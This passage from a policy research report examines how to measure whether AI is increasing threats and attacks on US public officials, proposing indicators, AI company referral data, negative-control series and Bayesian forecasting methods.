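Treating such groups as suspects would threaten their freedom to speak and organize, and people who want to object to a zoning decision might stay home if they expected the police to open a file on them. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that residents are already being arrested at public meetings about data centers. Some arrests may be justified, but an arrest for refusing to leave a microphone is not evidence of political violence. Veilleux-Lepage also warns that treating opposition as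 extremism could cause violence by confirming the belief that lawful complaint is useless.

Counting lawful opposition as extremism can make threats appear to rise when they haven't. Suppose that in one year there are five real threats and 1,000 lawful acts of opposition to AI, such as protests and angry speeches. If coders compiling a dataset of "anti-AI extremism" record all five threats and wrongly include 2 percent of the lawful acts, they record 25 incidents, of which 20 are errors. If lawful opposition triples the next year, while the number of threats and the error rate stay the same, they record 65. The recorded total rises by 160 percent, entirely because of misclassified lawful acts.

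Coders can avoid most of this by deciding what somebody did before they look at why. An act should enter the dataset only if it meets the definition of violence, threat or harassment used for every other cause, and the coder should record a grievance about AI only after that. In July 2026, for example, members of Extinction Rebellion threw balloons of hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands. Whether that was force against property depends on what the liquid could do to the building, not on who owned it.

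## Which indicators would show a change, and how should forecasts use them?

AI would affect different counts depending on whether it is a tool, an influence or a grievance. Someone who tracked only the total number of threats might notice a change without being able to tell which of these channels was responsible. The ten indicators below cover all three. Several divide a count by the number of officials, disputes or users, so that growth in those numbers isn't mistaken for growth in hostility.

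| Indicator | Source | Baseline period | Lag | Main bias | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on officials: uses of force against them or their homes, per year | ACLED, T2V | From 2020 (ACLED) or 2023 (T2V) | Weeks, then revisions | Very small numbers | Any |
| Threats per 100 officials, per quarter | CivicPulse survey, with an added question | From August 2022 | One quarter | Threatened officials may be likelier to answer | Any |
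| Share of threats that arrive electronically | Brennan Center survey, extended to other officials | Recent surveys only | One year | Small samples | Tool |
| Distinct senders per 1,000 threats | Police and mailroom logs (new) | Recode from 2021 | Months | Anonymous senders | Tool |
| AI share of charged cases: percentage with documented AI use | Court files (new) | Recode from 2021 | One to two years | Police don't search every device | Tool, influence |
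| Chatbot-first plans: charged cases in which the target or method first appeared in a chatbot's reply | Full chat logs (new) | None | One to two years | Incomplete logs | Influence |
| Officials impersonated with AI-made voice or video | FBI complaints (new category) | None | Months | Good fakes go unnoticed | Tool |
| Officeholders shown in sexual fakes on a fixed list of sites | Repeats of the American Sunlight Project's search (new) | One search, in 2024 | Days | Sites close or move | Tool |
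| Anti-AI incidents per 100 contested data centers | THD, ACLED notes and planning records (new) | Recode from 2023 | Two to three months | Quiet disputes go uncounted | Grievance |
| Accounts that AI companies refer to police over violence, per million users | Company reports (partial) | From July 2026 | Up to about nine months | Companies change their thresholds | Tool, influence |

Only the count of attacks is ready to use. CivicPulse asks officials whether they received threats but not how many, and the Brennan Center asks only election officials how threats arrived. OpenAI has published a single total for referrals. The other six indicators need new data collection, though police and courts already hold much of the material for three of them. The number of senders would probably be the easiest to add, because police already try to identify who sent each threat.

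New data should be monthly and, where old records survive, begin before ChatGPT's release. GZERO Media's *Political violence surges ahead of presidential election* reports that the U.S. Marshals counted 224 threats against judges in 2021 and 457 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between those years, so the totals alone can't show whether the growth started before or after its release.

### What AI companies disclose about referrals

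OpenAI gave its first count of police referrals on October 30, 2026, reporting more than 200 between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company didn't give a figure for any earlier quarter, or say how many referrals concerned threats to particular people or led to arrests. It also didn't say how many accounts it had banned for violence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*), so nobody can work out what share of banned users it refers to police. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the rate is about one referral per million users a quarter, or less.

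OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company refers users to the police. Software flags an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They pass the most worrying cases to a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A case can meet this standard even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date. A change at any of these steps can raise or lower the number of referrals.

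OpenAI has already lowered its threshold for referring cases to police. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm", according to the journalist Noor Al-Sibai. The 2026 wording drops "serious physical" and replaces "may refer" with "notify". After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told a Canadian minister that it had changed its referral protocol over the previous several months. Under the new protocol it would have told police about the shooter's account, which it banned in June 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). The new rules alone would therefore make referrals rise between 2025 and 2026.

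Canada's government also asked OpenAI to reassess a year of flagged messages, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Any resulting referrals will be counted long after the conversations themselves, so a useful series would date each referral by when its conversation took place.

Staffing also limits the number of referrals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. If OpenAI hired more reviewers, referrals would probably rise.

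New safeguards could raise or lower the number. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause accounts where this happens repeatedly. Some users will then stop before they reveal a plan, which would lower the number, but it could rise if reviewers look closely at every paused account.

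A referral is also not an incident. OpenAI cited press coverage of a Brazilian farmer as an example of a useful referral. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and spent 54 days in custody. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, Rijo reports. Without the replies, nobody can tell whether the chatbot influenced him or only recorded his thoughts.

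Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes less about violence. Anthropic (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of the year but lists no referrals over threats. Two referrals are known from the press, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both. In August, a user told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target, and the company called the San Francisco police. He said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Six weeks after his messages, a Florida woman told Claude she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her, and she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

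Only the Florida case involves a threat against a public office, so a count of referrals needs to record the target in each case. Common Dreams dates the San Francisco call a year earlier than Brinsa does, and reports that Anthropic didn't give the police the chat transcripts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, including fraud and cyberattacks, but not threats to officials. For its cyber cases, Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. Studies of threats to officials could try to estimate the same thing.

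Much better data exist on requests in the other direction, when police ask OpenAI for information about a user. The company's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025, together with OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, give these counts:

| Police requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account information, without chats | 57 | 224 | 620 |
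| Content of chats | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The total number of requests grew elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794. The requests concern every kind of crime, and much of the growth probably reflects investigators learning that they can make them. The series is therefore useful for checking the AI share of charged cases, which will rise as police seek chat logs more often.

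American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to one national center, which makes these reports more standardized than referrals about violence. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the center in the first half of 2026. No equivalent center receives referrals about violence. If governments created one, it should count accounts as well as reports, since OpenAI may file several child-safety reports about the same user.

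Rijo reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, though the company hasn't promised to include referral counts. Counts broken down by type of target would help researchers most. OpenAI could also make counts under its old and new referral rules comparable by applying both sets of rules to the same month of flagged accounts. Suppose it would refer 100 of those accounts under the old rules and 160 under the new ones. Then 200 referrals in a later quarter would correspond to about 125 under the old rules (200 / 1.6).

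### Series that AI should not affect

Epidemiologists check their results with negative controls, which are outcomes that share a study's biases but that the suspected cause can't affect. If the control rises as much as the outcome under study, something else probably caused the rise. Researchers studying threats could use several negative controls.

| Comparison series | What it helps rule out | Weakness |
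|---|---|---|
| Threats made in person | General hostility, when testing AI as a tool | A chatbot could influence someone who then makes a threat in person |
| Suspicious vehicles and packages reported by officials' offices | More reporting and wider police intake | One hoax mailing can cause a spike |
| Threats over wind farms and quarries | Anger at large building projects | The projects may differ in size and publicity |
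| Posts about unrelated subjects | Growth of the platforms | Says nothing about email or voicemail |

Suppose a police hotline records 40 percent more emailed threats than the year before and 25 percent more reports of suspicious vehicles. If better reporting caused the whole rise in vehicle reports and increased reports of emailed threats by the same proportion, the actual number of emailed threats grew by 12 percent (1.40 / 1.25 = 1.12). Politics, rather than AI, could explain that growth.

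To separate the effects of AI from those of politics, researchers also need to track a kind of threat that AI could affect but elections shouldn't. Threats to professional athletes and referees are a good candidate, because the people who make them can use the same chatbots and image generators as people who threaten mayors, but are mostly angry about games and lost bets. The growth of online betting could also increase these threats, so it would be wise to track threats to another group as well, such as hospital staff.

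### Patterns that point to each cause

Several causes can raise the same count, so no single indicator can identify the cause. Which other counts rise at the same time should depend on the cause.

| Explanation | Electronic threats | In-person threats | Attacks | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Up | Flat | Flat or slightly up | More fakes; threats to athletes rise too |
| AI as an influence | Up | Up | Up, mostly by people acting alone | More chatbot-first plans |
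| AI as a grievance | Up where there are data center disputes | Up in the same places | Up, against AI targets | More threats per data center than per wind farm; no fall in threats on other subjects |
| Change in reporting | Up | Up | Flat | Minor incidents grow most; surveys stay flat |
| General political conflict | Up | Up | Up | Spikes follow elections and shootings; threats to athletes stay flat |

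Chatbot influence and political conflict are the hardest to tell apart, since both can raise all three counts. Only complete chat logs would separate them with much confidence, which is why the indicator for chatbot-first plans is worth the effort to collect. Politics also affects what people discuss with chatbots, so a year of bitter politics could produce more violent conversations even if no chatbot encouraged anyone.

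The number of senders per 1,000 threats can be misleading on its own. If AI lets existing harassers send more messages, this ratio falls. If AI mainly brings in new people who send one threat each, which is arguably worse, the ratio stays the same or rises. Researchers should therefore also publish the total number of senders.

Several causes will usually operate at once. Suppose emailed threats to officials rise by 60 percent, in-person threats to officials by 20 percent, and threats to athletes, nearly all of them online, by 35 percent. Changes in hostility and reporting may account for the 20 percent rise common to both kinds of threat to officials. That leaves a further 33 percent rise in emailed threats unexplained (1.60 / 1.20 = 1.33), and the similar rise for athletes suggests that something has made online threats easier to send. AI could be the cause, but weaker moderation by the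 platforms would produce much the same pattern.

### From a baseline to a forecast

A forecaster who wanted a baseline for THD's count in 2028 could start from the 550 events of 2025. Because 2028 has a presidential election, the forecaster should then raise it. THD's count was 14 percent higher in 2024 than in 2023, which gives:

expected events in 2028 = 550 × 1.14 = 627

The adjustment is weak, because it comes from one election and some of that growth may reflect a more complete dataset. Removing the wave of threats after Charlie Kirk's murder from the 2025 figure could also set the baseline too low. THD recorded a similar wave in July 2024, so an ordinary year may well include one, and a baseline without such shocks would make most future years look alarming.

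If events were independent, the 95 percent range for the 2028 count would be about 555 to 700. But threats cluster, which widens the range. If their variance is ten times the mean, the standard deviation of the 2028 count is √(10 × 627), or about 79. The 2025 count that the forecast starts from is just as noisy, which adds an error of about 85 after the election adjustment. Combined, the two errors have a standard deviation of about 116, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 400 to 850.

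Now suppose the 2028 count turns out to be 750. A forecaster who had given a 20 percent chance to the idea that AI adds a quarter to the total, and an 80 percent chance to no effect, should compare how well the two predicted the result. With AI's effect the expected count was 784, and without it 627. A count near 750 is about 1.7 times as likely under the first, so:

new odds = (0.20 / 0.80) × 1.7 ≈ 0.42

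Odds of 0.42 are a probability of about 30 percent. That figure overstates the probability that AI increased the total, because the forecaster compared only two possibilities. The same count equally supports any other cause that could have increased the total by a quarter.

### Alarms for rare attacks

Attacks need different treatment because they are rare. If a state averages two attacks on officials a year and the attacks are independent, five or more will occur by chance in about 5 percent of years, so an analyst might reasonably set an alarm at five.

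But if the analyst watches 20 such states, they can expect one alarm a year even though nothing has changed, and the chance of at least one is about 66 percent. A journalist who hears only about the state with the alarm will think something unusual has happened there.

Raising the threshold to eight attacks cuts the chance of any false alarm among the 20 states to about 2 percent, but it also makes the alarm nearly useless. If the true rate in one state doubled to four attacks a year, that state would reach eight attacks in only 5 percent of years, while it would reach five in 37 percent. The lower threshold is better as long as people respond to an alarm by reading the case files rather than announcing a trend.

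Updating the expected rate avoids the choice between alarm and no alarm. The usual method describes uncertainty about the rate with a gamma distribution, which has two numbers. Gamma(4, 2) represents about as much information as four attacks in two years, and its mean is 4 / 2, or two attacks a year. After each year, the forecaster adds the new attacks to the first number and one year to the second:

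new mean = (4 + 5) / (2 + 1) = 3

A year with five attacks raises the expected rate from two attacks a year to three. If the next year has two attacks, the expected rate falls to 11 / 4, or 2.75.

The more earlier evidence there is, the less a new year of data moves the estimate. With ten years of records averaging two attacks a year, the starting distribution would be Gamma(20, 10), and a year with five attacks would raise the mean only to 25 / 11, or about 2.3. T2V has only a few years of data, so forecasts that rely on it should respond more to each new year.

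Uncertainty about the rate also makes a year with many attacks more likely in the forecast. Under Gamma(4, 2), the chance of five or more attacks in a year is 9 percent, compared with 5 percent if the forecaster knew the rate was exactly two. After a year with five attacks, the chance of five or more the next year rises to 21 percent.

These figures still rest on the assumption that attacks are independent once the rate is known. That assumption fails when attackers copy each other, or when one gunman visits several homes in a night, as in Minnesota in 2025. Counting attackers instead of targets fixes the problem of one gunman with several targets, but not the problem of copycats.

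### The record of existing forecasts

Forecasters have already tried to predict American political violence, and have mostly had trouble with the questions. One question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, was *Will political violence in the US increase in 2025?* The choices were a rise of more than 5 percent, a fall of more than 5 percent or little change. In a copy of the page from July 2025, the chance of a rise was 46 percent. It was 62 percent by October, after Kirk's murder, and later reached 64 percent. Only 17 people had taken part, so these numbers are closer to a small group's opinion than to a market's.

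The question's author planned to settle it mainly with ACLED's American data, along with a federal report on domestic terrorism and ADL's annual report on extremist murders. In April 2026 the author reported that the federal report might never appear, for lack of funding. ACLED seemed to have switched to monthly reporting in a way that hid its old annual figures. That left the ADL report, which covers only killings, a small part of political violence. The author warned that the question might end without an answer.

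The 5 percent threshold would have been a problem even with better sources. In a country with 100 independent incidents a year and no underlying change, chance alone would move the count by more than 5 percent in about seven years out of ten. The author also planned to give riots less weight than deadly violence but didn't specify the weights, so two careful people could have reached different answers from the same data.

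Other Manifold questions vary in how much they leave to judgment. *How many Americans will die due to political violence in 2024?* drew complaints because its creator promised to interpret "political violence" "fairly broadly". *During what months will someone be killed by US election-related political violence?* is narrower. It requires a death inside the United States directly caused by election-related violence and gives examples of political killings that wouldn't count, but someone would still have to decide what motivated each killer.

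A set of questions can be more informative than a single one. Metaculus combines forecasts on 153 questions about American democracy into a Democracy Threat Index, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* reviews. One question is whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election. The index rises when forecasters think such events have become more likely, even if none has happened. Its expected level for 2027 and 2028 peaked at 47 percent in late 2025 and then fell to 39 percent.

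The index's most important weakness for studying AI and violence is its choice of questions. Bright Line Watch, an academic group, selects them, and Astral Codex Ten notes that they include bribery through cryptocurrency, a form of corruption that so far involves mostly one party. The index's values for 2021 to 2024 are also hard to trust, because they come from checking whether events on a list written in 2025 had already happened. A list about AI and threats written in 2026 would have the same flaw. It would include the use of chatbots to make fake nude images of politicians, and there would be almost no cases in 2018, though harassers were already making sexual fakes by other means. Such an index is informative only about the years after its list is written.

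A January 2026 statistical model of the AI Incident Database, which covers AI incidents in general, predicts 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents by 2030, or growth of roughly 43 to 62 percent a year. The model treats incidents as independent of one another and assumes that growth won't slow once most people use AI. In tests on 2022 to 2024, it did much better than a simple extension of the recent average in 2024, when incidents surged, but it didn't do better in all three years. One person compiled half of the reports in the database, so the forecast partly depends on how much time that person has. The model also predicts only how often AI will be present in recorded incidents.

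Researchers have a longer record of forecasting armed conflict. ViEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths in conflict up to three years ahead. ACLED's Conflict Alert System, CAST, predicts the number of violent events in each country several months ahead. Both publish their forecasts in advance, so anyone can check them later.

Conflict forecasting systems do best where fighting is already under way, because recent violence is the strongest predictor of violence in the near future. They do much worse at predicting new outbreaks, which the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the hard problem of conflict prediction. In 2020 ViEWS held a competition to predict changes in conflict deaths across Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, and models trained on past violence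 tend to miss sudden escalations of this kind. An effect of AI on attacks in the United States would be even harder to forecast, because there would be no earlier example to train models on.

Conflict forecasters also compare each model with a very simple rule, such as predicting no change from the last period. The Capitol Police cases show why this is useful. For 2023 to 2025, the straight line fitted to the years from 2017 to 2022 missed the actual count by an average of 2,256 cases, while predicting the previous year's count missed by an average of 2,479. The line's average error was about 9 percent smaller, but only because it did better in 2025. In 2023 and 2024, it did worse than the simple rule.

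### Two model questions

A good forecasting question about AI and threats has to be resolvable even if the data are revised, the definitions change or the source is no longer available. The first question below is about total threats, and the second is about AI's share of them.

| | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will THD record at least 25 percent more events for 2027 than for 2026? | In what percentage of federal cases charged in 2027 over threats to public officials will court files document the use of generative AI? |
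| Data | The 2026 count as of March 31, 2027, and the 2027 count as of March 31, 2028 | All such cases, or a random 100 if there are more, using documents public by December 31, 2028 |
| What counts | Every event that THD includes | A statement by police, prosecutors or the defendant that the defendant used AI to write the threat, make an image or voice, research the target or discuss the plan. An official's suspicion doesn't count |
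| Revisions | Ignore later additions; the question's author saves a public copy on each date | Ignore later filings |
| Changed rules | Use the old definition if THD still publishes a count for it; otherwise cancel | Two coders apply the written rule separately, and a third settles disagreements |
| Lost source | If THD covers at least nine months of 2027, compare the same months of 2026; otherwise cancel | If the federal court database closes, use Justice Department announcements for the same cases; cancel if fewer than 30 have usable files |

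The first question allows three months for late additions to each year's data. Under the nine-month rule, the question can still be resolved if THD loses its funding late in the year, as the federal report on the Manifold market's list apparently did.

If nothing changes between 2026 and 2027, and counts vary as much as in the forecast for 2028, the chance of a 25 percent rise is about 12 percent. The midterm elections may have raised the 2026 count, and if they added 10 percent, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A forecaster who expects AI to increase threats would give a higher chance.

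The second question has no published baseline, so forecasters should begin with a pilot. They might guess that 10 percent of files will document AI use, and give that guess as much weight as ten cases. If they then search 60 recent files and find three that document it, the estimate becomes (1 + 3) / (10 + 60), or about 6 percent. They should then raise the estimate somewhat for 2027, since police ask for chat logs more often every year.

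The number of threats and the share of cases involving AI are most useful together. Suppose threats rise from 1,000 to 1,300 and court files document a role for AI in 10 percent of charged cases. If charged cases resemble the rest and the files are complete, AI was a tool or a direct influence in about 130 of the 1,300 threats. Even if none of those 130 would have happened without AI, at least 170 of the 300 extra threats need another explanation.
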